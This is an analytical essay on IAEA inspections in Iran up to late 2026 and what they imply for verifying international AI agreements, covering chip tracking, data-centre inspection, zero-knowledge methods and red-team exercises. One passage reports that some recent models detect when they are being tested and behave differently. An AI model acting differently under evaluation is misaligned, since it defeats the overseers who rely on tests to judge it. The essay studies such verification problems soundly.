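In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It also claimed to suspend Modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule required notice only six months before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA says Iran cannot suspend the newer rule by itself, as the Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* explains.

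Some cameras kept running for a while. Western governments dropped a planned rebuke in September 2021 after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. In June 2022 Iran removed many of the cameras.

In November 2024, inspectors still regularly inspected the declared plants at Natanz and Fordow (IAEA, 2024), but they could no longer monitor centrifuge production. In Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association pointed out that Iran had been able to make more centrifuges than it installed at those two plants. She saw a real risk that some were at a site the IAEA did not know about.

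By mid-June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, roughly 36 times the amount in the stockpile the deal allowed. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further.

### Strikes, snapback and war

The IAEA board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day (Murphy, 2026). The United States struck three sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025).

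Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had triggered snapback at the end of August, about seven weeks before the mechanism expired. According to the Quad's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), issued by Western powers, six UN resolutions were back in force a month later. Russia and China had opposed this. The 2015 text prevented them from blocking it, but they could refuse to recognise the result. Iran's mission in Vienna argued, in a note published by Mehr News Agency (2026), that the resolutions had no legal basis and that some permanent members of the Council also rejected them.

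Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection arrangements in Cairo on 9 September. Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) gives this chronology in what it presents as the text of an IAEA report.

On 27 February 2026 the agency reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's enriched uranium, an unbroken record of where the material was and how much there was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a war that was still going on in December. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump justified the attack partly by the uncertainty about Iran's programme. That uncertainty came largely from Iran's restrictions since 2021 and from the earlier bombing, after which Iran closed the damaged sites to inspectors.

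### Did the June 2026 accord allow inspections?

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a three-page interim accord on 17 June 2026, and NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) published the full text. Within a week, the Americans, the Iranians and the IAEA had each given a different account of what the accord meant for inspectors.

Under its paragraph 8, the two countries would deal with the enriched uranium through "a mechanism that will be mutually agreed upon". At a minimum, the uranium would be down-blended (mixed with less enriched uranium) on site under IAEA supervision. Under paragraph 9, Iran would maintain the "status quo" of its programme until there was a final deal.

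Defense One reported the American claim and Iran's denial, and Mint (2026) reported the exchange between the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi.

| Speaker | Claim | How it compares with the text |
|---|---|---|
| US Vice President JD Vance | Iran had agreed to let inspectors return | The text contains no date and no general right of return |
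| Grossi, 24 June | The accord put the work under IAEA supervision, so inspections were "going to happen" | Right about down-blending, but only once the two countries had agreed how to do it |
| Gharibabadi, 24 June | Only a final agreement would decide about inspections | Right about the timing under paragraph 8, but Iran already had to admit inspectors under its safeguards agreement |

Vance may have been relying on something Iran promised in the talks, but the document contains no such promise. The "status quo" at the bombed plants was that inspectors could not get in.

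Supervised down-blending would also have verified less than an inspection. Inspectors could have watched Iran dilute the uranium it brought to them, but they would have needed to search for more to know whether it had brought all of it. Paragraph 8 also sets no deadlines, while Section Q, despite the complaints about it in 2015, at least set one for each stage of a disputed request.

Critics also attacked paragraph 7, which committed the United States to ending the IAEA board's resolutions on Iran as part of the final deal, although the United States has only one of the board's 35 votes. Andrea Stricker, a critic of the accord, told Fortune (2026) that this amounted to closing the case on Iran's undeclared material.

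None of the three readings was ever tested. The accord soon broke down over control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), and the United States restored its naval blockade of Iran on 14 July.

### The referral and Iran's refusal

On 9 September the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The board cited Iran's failure to cooperate over old uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The missing stockpile made the matter urgent. The four sponsoring powers noted in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the board had put off this step since June 2025 to give Iran time.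 Iran had not let inspectors into any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that American and Israeli strikes made safe access "materially impossible". Grossi had rejected that argument two days earlier, telling reporters that his staff worked near the front lines in Ukraine and that he could negotiate similar precautions with Iran (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Iran then admitted inspectors to its Bushehr power plant on 12–15 September, but that plant runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and was not a source of concern.

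In its next report, on 13 November, the agency proposed "incremental steps" towards a return of inspectors. It said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material, as quoted by the Hürriyet Daily News. Two days later Gharibabadi refused access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was over for good. According to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), he suspected that the request was really meant to measure how well American weapons had worked.

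On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of the bombed facilities unless it condemned the strikes (Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). On 1 December, while Qatar was still trying to restart the talks, Trump told reporters, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (CBS News' *Live Updates*).

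### "Unable to verify" is not "Iran took it"

The agency's double negative comes from Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which allows the board to report Iran to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The board does not have to show that Iran diverted any nuclear material. If it did, a state could avoid being reported by keeping inspectors out.

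If inspectors could reach the stores, they could check whether the expected 440.9 kg of uranium was still there. If they measured only 300 kg, they would have to find out whether Iran had moved the other 140.9 kg or a bomb had buried it. In late 2026 they could not measure anything. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no work to repair the damaged plants. That is mildly reassuring about enrichment there, but it does not locate the uranium, which Iran could store in containers small enough to move by lorry.

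Each side has used the phrase for its own purposes. Tabnak stressed that the November report did not prove diversion, which is true, but the report did not rule it out either. Gharibabadi accused Iran's enemies of bombing the plants, disrupting verification and then using the disruption as a pretext. This is a fair account of how the inspections stopped in June 2025, but it leaves out the monitoring that Iran had ended in 2021. Western governments have treated the same uncertainty as grounds for pressure, and Trump treated it as one reason for war.

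Iran's refusal of inspections is some evidence that it has something to hide, but the United States and Israel made its behaviour much harder to interpret by bombing the sites. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely Iran would be to refuse if it had nothing to hide. In an example with invented numbers, there is a 30% chance before any refusal that Iran has diverted uranium, and if it has, it refuses inspections 95% of the time. In peacetime, an innocent Iran might refuse 20% of the time, and a refusal would raise the chance of diversion from 30% to 67%. In a war, an innocent Iran might refuse 80% of the time for fear of giving away targets, and a refusal would raise the chance only to 34%.

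### Who was right in 2015?

The supporters were right about declared sites. Inspectors measured what they had promised to measure, and Iran's enrichment at known plants did not greatly surprise them, even after 2019. Snapback also worked as designed. Ernest Moniz argued in July 2025 that Iran would never have had its 60% uranium if the deal had stayed in force, since the caps ran until early 2031 (Chaffee, in *Key JCPOA Negotiator Talks Prospects for New Deal*). The caps would have forbidden that stock. Moniz is guessing that Iran would have kept to them, though its conduct up to 2019 supports his view.

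The critics were right that Iran had not told the truth about its past, that the IAEA closed its file on the subject too early, and that Iran would stall over undeclared sites. They also had a point about how easily Iran could withdraw access. Iran dropped the Additional Protocol unilaterally, though nearly three years after the United States had stopped keeping its side of the deal.

The record is weak evidence about hidden sites. A critic who thought there was a 10% chance each year that Iran would start a secret plant would still have put the chance of no attempt in the deal's first 28 months at about 78%. Both sides predicted a clean record over so short a time, and the record would not include a site that inspectors had missed. Shortly before the 2025 war, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says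 Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Nobody outside Iran can say whether anyone would have discovered the plant if Iran had not disclosed it.

We also can't know what Iran would have done once the limits expired, because the deal collapsed before the first big centrifuge limits were due to lapse after ten years. Senator Schumer and many others had worried more about what Iran would do then than about the 24 days.

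Supporters of the deal, like Paul Nitze before them, counted on governments to use the time that inspections gave them. This part of the 2015 argument got the least attention and has probably held up worst. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, and the IAEA reported it promptly. Governments received accurate reports about the growing stock for four years but never agreed on a response that stopped it. The growth stopped only when Israel and the United States bombed the plants, and the reports stopped then too.

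## How far does the Iran case carry over to AI agreements?

Under an international agreement on AI, citizens would again have to accept or reject inspections they could not judge, as they did in 2015. In most respects the problem would be harder. Inspectors in Iran could look for uranium, which leaves traces that laboratories can measure years later. AI leaves nothing quite like that, and many of the methods that might make up for the lack of traces are still research projects.

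Developers train an AI model by feeding huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training one of the most advanced models takes thousands of chips and several months. The result is a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

### What inspectors would have to check

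Governments might want to limit the size of training runs, what data centres use their chips for, or how companies release finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists possible rules of this sort. One would make developers test advanced models for risks to international security. Another would stop them from training or widely releasing a model while its risks were unmanageable.

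They argue that the checking would be much the same whatever the rule. Inspectors would have to find out which models, data and code a developer had used, and then run tests on them. To be confident that a country was complying, they would need to confirm four things:

1. The developer produced its declared models, and their outputs, in the way it claims.
2. Those models have the properties the rules require, such as a low enough score on a test for dangerous abilities.
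3. The known data centres did no large-scale work that their owners left out of their declarations.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

Baker and colleagues adapted this list from a framework the IAEA uses, and it has the same gap between declared and undeclared sites. They point out that a violator would choose whichever of the four was easiest to get around. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting cheating on the first three and a 20% chance on the fourth, a violator would build a hidden data centre and face only a 20% chance of being caught. A politician could then truthfully say that inspectors check every declared training run, and voters might not realise that those checks don't cover hidden data centres.

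### Which methods are ready?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how soon governments could use various verification methods. The first three judgements in the table are theirs, and the rest come from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip registry | Owners report how many AI chips they have and where, and record each sale | Less than a year to set up |
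| Data-centre inspections | Inspectors count chips and leave cameras behind | Technically possible now, but politically difficult |
| Location checks by the chips themselves | A chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows how far away it can be | At least two years away |
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a log of what they run | Probably easy to get around without much more research |
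| Devices attached to chips | Taps read the data passing between chips, and sensors measure their power use | Probably easy to get around without much more research |
| Reports by staff | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Ready, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Simple and already used elsewhere, with the same doubt |
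| Intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already used elsewhere, with the same doubt |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, and that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. They estimated how long the work would take without predicting that anyone would do it, so the methods may be no closer to ready after two years.

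Inspectors need no new technology to count chips, but they would have trouble knowing how many there should be. Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Inspectors would therefore start with the same problem the IAEA had after 2021, when it could no longer account for all of Iran's centrifuges. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

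They would also need to know what the chips were doing. One approach is to add up the computing time that a data centre can explain and see whether the rest is enough for a violation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a data centre has 20,000 chips, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors confirm declared work that accounts for 95% of those hours, leaving 720,000 unexplained. A forbidden training run that needs 10,000 chips for 90 days takes 21.6 million chip-hours, so it would use up 30 months of unexplained time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to a tenth, it would take only three months. Even without better algorithms, ten such data centres could finish the run in three months by pooling their unexplained time.

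Scher and Thiergart think a simpler measure is promising, in which inspectors would let small groups of chips, say 128, exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection could still carry text answers to users, but would be too slow for the group to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors could check this by looking at the cables, without seeing the code.

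Whether staff report a violation depends on how many of them know about it and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%, compared with about 18% if 20 people know. Employees in an authoritarian country may also have much more to fear from reporting one than employees in California.

Staff reports and intelligence are the easiest methods for voters to understand, but the evidence would be secret. Baker and colleagues want staff to report through non-public channels, partly to protect commercial and state secrets. Scientists could openly study the design of a power sensor or a network tap, but few voters could follow their work. If an AI agreement were signed soon, the public would therefore have to rely heavily on evidence it could not see, as it did with classified assessments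 of Iran.

### How the evidence differs

| Feature | Iran | AI | The public's difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting evidence | Uranium particles | Files, logs, bills and people's memories | Greater |
| What outsiders can see | Some plants, though a state can hide small ones | Very large data centres, but not their computing | Smaller for finding big sites, greater for knowing their use |
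| A significant violation | Enough uranium for a bomb | No agreed measure of danger | Greater |
| How fast a violator gains | About a year under the deal | Months to train a model, perhaps hours to misuse one | Greater |
| The host's secrets | Military sites and centrifuge designs | Weights, algorithms and users' data | Greater |

**Lasting evidence.** A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A violator could copy it, take the drive away and erase the original before inspectors arrived. If the file was encrypted, destroying the key would make it unreadable in seconds. Access after 24 days would come too late. Records of electricity use and chip purchases are harder to erase, but they show only that a data centre was busy. Detecting a forbidden training run is therefore more like detecting weapons research on a computer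 than detecting enrichment, which leaves physical traces that voters in 2015 could at least picture, such as dust in a ventilation duct.

**What outsiders can see.** If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a data centre with 50,000 of them uses 70 megawatts, which is more than 50,000 average American homes use. That is hard to hide, and journalists can look for such places on satellite pictures. Scher and Thiergart thought that a search might find secret data centres of that size, but that a state could easily hide smaller ones among ordinary computers. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the RAND paper, similarly thought it might be very feasible to keep track of the ten largest data centres, but much harder to track the top hundred or thousand (Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*).

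The IAEA can judge how serious a violation is by using the 25 kg of uranium-235 that it associates with one bomb. For AI, Scher and Thiergart used the size of a training run as a rough stand-in for danger, because nobody yet knows how to sort future models into safe and dangerous ones. Voters could read a limit on training runs in a treaty, as they could read the 300 kg limit on Iran's uranium, but they could not tell whether it made anyone safer. Baker and colleagues admit that proving a developer had kept to a limit would not show that the limit was a good one.

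Arguments over numbers can hide this sort of uncertainty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the number of on-site inspections each side would allow per year summed up how far apart the United States and the Soviet Union were on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered two or three. Anyone could see the difference, but only seismologists could say whether seven inspections were enough.

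A rule could instead require a model to pass a safety test, but the science of such tests is immature. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that some recent models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve this. Inspectors measuring uranium do not face this problem, because its composition is the same whether or not they measure it.

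Brundage thought AI breakout times might be hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important changes, such as switching off a safety feature. He added that the most dangerous activities might take months, and that nobody knew. A 24-day dispute would last more than a quarter of a 90-day training run, and misusing an existing model could take much less time than that. Governments failed to agree in four years on how to stop Iran's stock of 60% uranium from growing. With AI they might have only days, and the public might hear about the violation only afterwards.

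AI inspections could expose more of the host's secrets than nuclear inspections do, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the finished product, while one who sees a centrifuge can't take it home. Unlike the JCPOA, an agreement between the United States and China would probably also subject both sides to inspection, which could put Chinese inspectors in American data centres. In 2015, Americans worried that inspectors would see too little in Iran, and Iranians worried that they would see too much. Under a mutual agreement, each public would worry both that its own inspectors saw too little abroad and that foreign inspectors saw too much at home.

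### Checking a secret without seeing it

Arms control has dealt with part of the secrecy problem before. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors measured neutrons to tell the missiles apart without opening them. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed.

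*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2014 paper by the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, proposed a method that would reveal even less. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that an object the host presents as a warhead matches a reference warhead that both sides accept as real.

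1. The host prepares two sets of neutron detectors and secretly loads each detector with some counts in advance. It chooses the numbers so that neutrons passing through a real warhead will bring every detector up to the same agreed total, say 5,000.
2. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object.
3. A machine sends neutrons through both.
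4. The inspector reads the totals.

Suppose a real warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through to the detector at one position. The host has already loaded 3,800 counts into the detector, so the total is 5,000. A fake with some of its plutonium missing lets 1,700 through, which brings the total to 5,500. Chance would rarely move a count of 5,000 by more than about 200, so the inspector knows something is wrong. If the object is real, the inspector sees about 5,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the shape or the materials inside.

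The host could try to cheat by loading only 3,300 counts into the set meant for the fake. But the inspector chooses where each set goes, so the host has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. After five rounds, its chance of going undetected is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

The method cannot show whether the reference warhead is real. If the host supplied a fake one, every matching fake would pass. The inventors suggested taking the reference warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile, because a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. They also chose detectors that record neutrons as bubbles, so neither side would have to trust the other's electronics.

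AI inspections could work by repeating parts of a training run. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each saved copy. The inspector picks some intervals at random, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats the computing for those intervals and reports only whether the results match. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, 50 random checks would have a 92% chance of catching at least one.

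Scher and Thiergart called a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Each side would have to believe that the other had not hidden a weakness in some of the most complicated electronics ever made, and bubbles can't replace those electronics. Some Nvidia chips can run code that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a powerful state. Repeating a declared run also can't show that the developer did no other runs elsewhere.

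Even if these methods gave both governments good reason to be confident, citizens would not automatically be confident too. The inspector trusts the warhead result because she made the random choices herself. Citizens would see only a published list of numbers near 5,000, which anyone could have made up. A film of the inspection would not help much, because the two governments could have agreed on the choices beforehand. The method deliberately gives the inspector very little information she could pass on, so she would have very little evidence that could convince anyone else.

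Mathematicians have also invented digital proofs that anyone with the right software can check. These might eventually help verify some claims about AI, though producing them for a large model takes an enormous amount of extra computing. Most citizens would still have to trust the people who wrote the software and the people who confirmed which chips were running.

### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

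Several people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that most analyses of the proposed agency stress the limits of the model. Critics argue that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies do most AI development. They also say that AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger.

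Nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves. Fujimoto and Benz also object that AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are studying what goes on inside models, but their results are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that governments could start by sharing information to build confidence.

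The usual reply is that inspectors should track chips instead of software. Hatz reports that Baker argued in an earlier paper, from 2023, that this could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification had been. Brundage thinks chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because "there is only one TSMC and one ASML", while nine countries have nuclear weapons. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Comparing companies with nuclear-armed states is a little odd, but he is right that few places can make the best chips.

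This advantage may not last. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own supply chain. He thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China succeeds, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. American export controls keep AI chips in fewer countries for now, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would be harder for foreigners to count.

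Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because both are machines that can do permitted or forbidden work and look the same afterwards. A model's weights are more like enriched uranium, because they are the dangerous product, but people can copy them. Iran no longer had the low-enriched uranium it shipped abroad, whereas a country that deleted a model in front of inspectors could still have a hidden copy. Chip inspections would not find that copy unless someone ran it on a large scale.

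Private developers complicate the politics. Iran's atomic energy organisation answered to the government that signed the deal, whereas the United States would be making promises on behalf of several rival companies, each with secrets to protect from the others. Legislators would hear from experts whose employers could gain or lose a lot of money, so independent advice might be even scarcer than in 2015. But engineers in private companies often change jobs, and a government would find it hard to keep all of them quiet.

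Limits on AI may also go out of date, because a limit on computing becomes weaker whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train a model. A 300 kg stock of low-enriched uranium, by contrast, means much the same in 2030 as it did in 2015. One answer is to limit the trained model's performance instead. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

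A limit on perplexity would still work if training became more efficient. But inspectors would need access to every model to measure its perplexity, while they can count chips without touching a model. The score also depends on the text they use, and a developer could deliberately make a model score badly. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be. Voters would probably find a perplexity limit even harder to judge than a limit on chips.

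Hatz answers the critics differently, arguing that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, for example by showing what would not work. The Iran case is useful in this way because its political lessons do not depend on chips being like uranium. One lesson is that inspectors can be right and still not prevent a crisis. Brundage observed that "bombs are still falling" even though almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran.

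*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) draws a similar lesson from chemical weapons. The OPCW, which monitors them, can begin an inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, so governments can agree to much shorter deadlines than Iran's 24 days. But when the OPCW found that Syria had broken the rules, tougher action failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and had a veto. The United States and China also have vetoes, so neither could be credibly threatened with UN sanctions, as Iran was through snapback. If one cheated on an AI agreement, the other could do little under the agreement except stop complying too.

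### Where AI diplomacy stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, no binding international agreement appeared to provide for inspections of advanced AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but the treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It relies on reports from its members rather than on inspections of data centres.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed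 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could prevent misunderstandings, but they would not let either country check what the other had told it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In AsiaOne's account, he did not explain how either side would check this. Checking would be extremely difficult, because a record that an officer approved an attack can't show whether he thought about it or just pressed a button. Xi's published words were more general. He said that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

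Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported. Other governments wanted more. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The UN General Assembly planned an informal meeting on 15 December to build support for a global dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

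Six US companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The auditors could give the public some independent information, but each company would hire its own, whereas Iran could not choose who ran the IAEA. The accord is also voluntary, and binds neither the companies nor anyone in China.

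Some people in the industry wanted more than this. Employees had written a letter asking for tools to pace AI development, and Altman endorsed Pachocki's proposal for common limits. *AI needs trust*, published in September by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that AI arms control would fail without a way to check commitments.

Americans seemed open to slower AI development. In an Associated Press–NORC poll from early October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). But they might not trust an agreement to slow it down. Pew asked Americans in 2015 how confident they were that anyone could monitor Iran, but no pollster seems to have published a similar question about an AI treaty.

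## What could make AI verification easier to defend in public?

Some of the trouble over inspections in 2015 came from decisions that governments could have made differently. Negotiators of an AI agreement could try six things:

1. State the longest possible delay, and what the inspections have to be able to catch, before the talks end.
2. Stage violations to see whether inspectors detect them, and publish the results.
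3. Let sceptics choose experts who may examine the evidence.
4. Publish what is confidential and why, and have legislators with security clearances review it.
5. Publish regular reports on compliance.
6. Brief panels of citizens on the terms and ask for their judgement.

No government seems to have tried all six together. Much of the evidence about them comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. But its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already has 307 certified monitoring facilities around the world (CTBTO, 2026).

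### Stating the worst case early

Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had talked of "anywhere, anytime" access, so the 24-day limit looked like a retreat. If officials had said in the spring of 2015 that a dispute might take about three weeks, critics would still have objected, but they could not have complained of a broken promise.

A time limit means little unless people also know what inspectors are supposed to catch. The CTBTO says publicly that its network can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That figure was useful in February 2026, when US officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO said it had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tonnes, and could not tell what had caused them. A reader who knew the limit could see that the findings neither confirmed the accusation nor meant that the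 network had failed.

The parties also have to agree on what they are measuring. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, note that the test-ban treaty does not define a nuclear test. The United States interprets the treaty as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. An AI agreement would have to specify whether further training of an existing model counts as a new training run.

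There is little evidence that admitting a drawback early wins people over. The Maryland panel read about the 24 days, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell what difference that made.

The main drawback is that this weakens the negotiators' bargaining position. If a government announces that it could accept a ten-day delay, the other side has no reason to offer five. If the talks end at 14 days, opponents will call it a collapse. Hinderstein also argues that negotiators can safely leave some technical matters unresolved. In 2015 they had not settled which Iranian-made reactor fuel would be exempt from the uranium cap, so they agreed on a process for deciding later and gave the United States a veto. That worked for an obscure question about fuel, but critics were certain to ask how long inspectors would have to wait. Governments could publish the detection standard during the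 talks, and the time limit as soon as they agree on it, while they can still change the rest of the text.

### Staging a violation

The public could not examine the Energy Department's clean-up experiments, but the CTBTO has tested its inspectors more openly. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes a five-week exercise in Jordan in late 2014, in which the fictional country of Alluvia accused its neighbour Maridia of a secret test.

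In an exercise beside the Dead Sea, forty inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometres of a fictional country called Maridia for signs of a nuclear explosion. The people playing Maridia's officials acted much as critics expected Iran to act. When a loose cap came off a pipe in an inspector's hand, the officials threatened to bar the team from the site. They also delayed its drilling machines for a few days and closed off an old quarry, citing security. The treaty allows a host to put four square kilometres off limits. The inspectors narrowed 29 suspicious areas down to two, eventually drilled at the quarry, and found forms of xenon and argon that an expert called strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. Maridia blamed the xenon on a factory making medical isotopes.

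Outsiders could learn from this exercise how a host might stall and how inspectors could respond. The head of the evaluation team thought the inspectors had improved since the previous exercise in 2008, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*. But the exercise could not show how often they would succeed. Nobody had set off a bomb, so the organisers had to supply the evidence for inspectors to find, and a method that fails half the time could still succeed once. Inspectors would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that they succeed at least nine times in ten. The exercise cost about $10.3 million, according to Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, so 29 of them would cost roughly $300 million.

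Some tests of AI verification should be cheaper. A "red team", people who play the part of cheats, could try to hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work in a data centre that inspectors already monitor. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, and think such efforts will determine whether governments one day have tested methods or only a few early ideas. Testing whether anyone can find a hidden data centre would be harder, because somebody would have to build or borrow one.

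Publishing failures would also show real cheats what works. The inspectors could publish the rules, the number of trials and the number of misses straight away, but keep the red team's successful tricks secret until they had a defence against them.

### Letting sceptics' experts look

Moniz, the expert who could best explain the Iran inspections, had negotiated them. Olli Heinonen, a leading critic of the arrangement at Parchin, had to guess how the sampling there worked. AI verification might be easier to defend if the leaders of the opposing party could name three specialists who would see the same evidence as the government's experts and could publish their conclusions. The nearest precedents are cases in which independent experts had some of the evidence and could discuss it without a government's permission.

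The accusation against China is a good example. On 17 February 2026 Christopher Yeaw of the US State Department said there was "very little possibility" that the 2020 event was anything but an explosion. He gave its magnitude, 2.75, and said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded it. Those details were enough for Ben Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, to offer a second opinion. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Dando thought the pattern of waves fitted an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so the event might have been natural.

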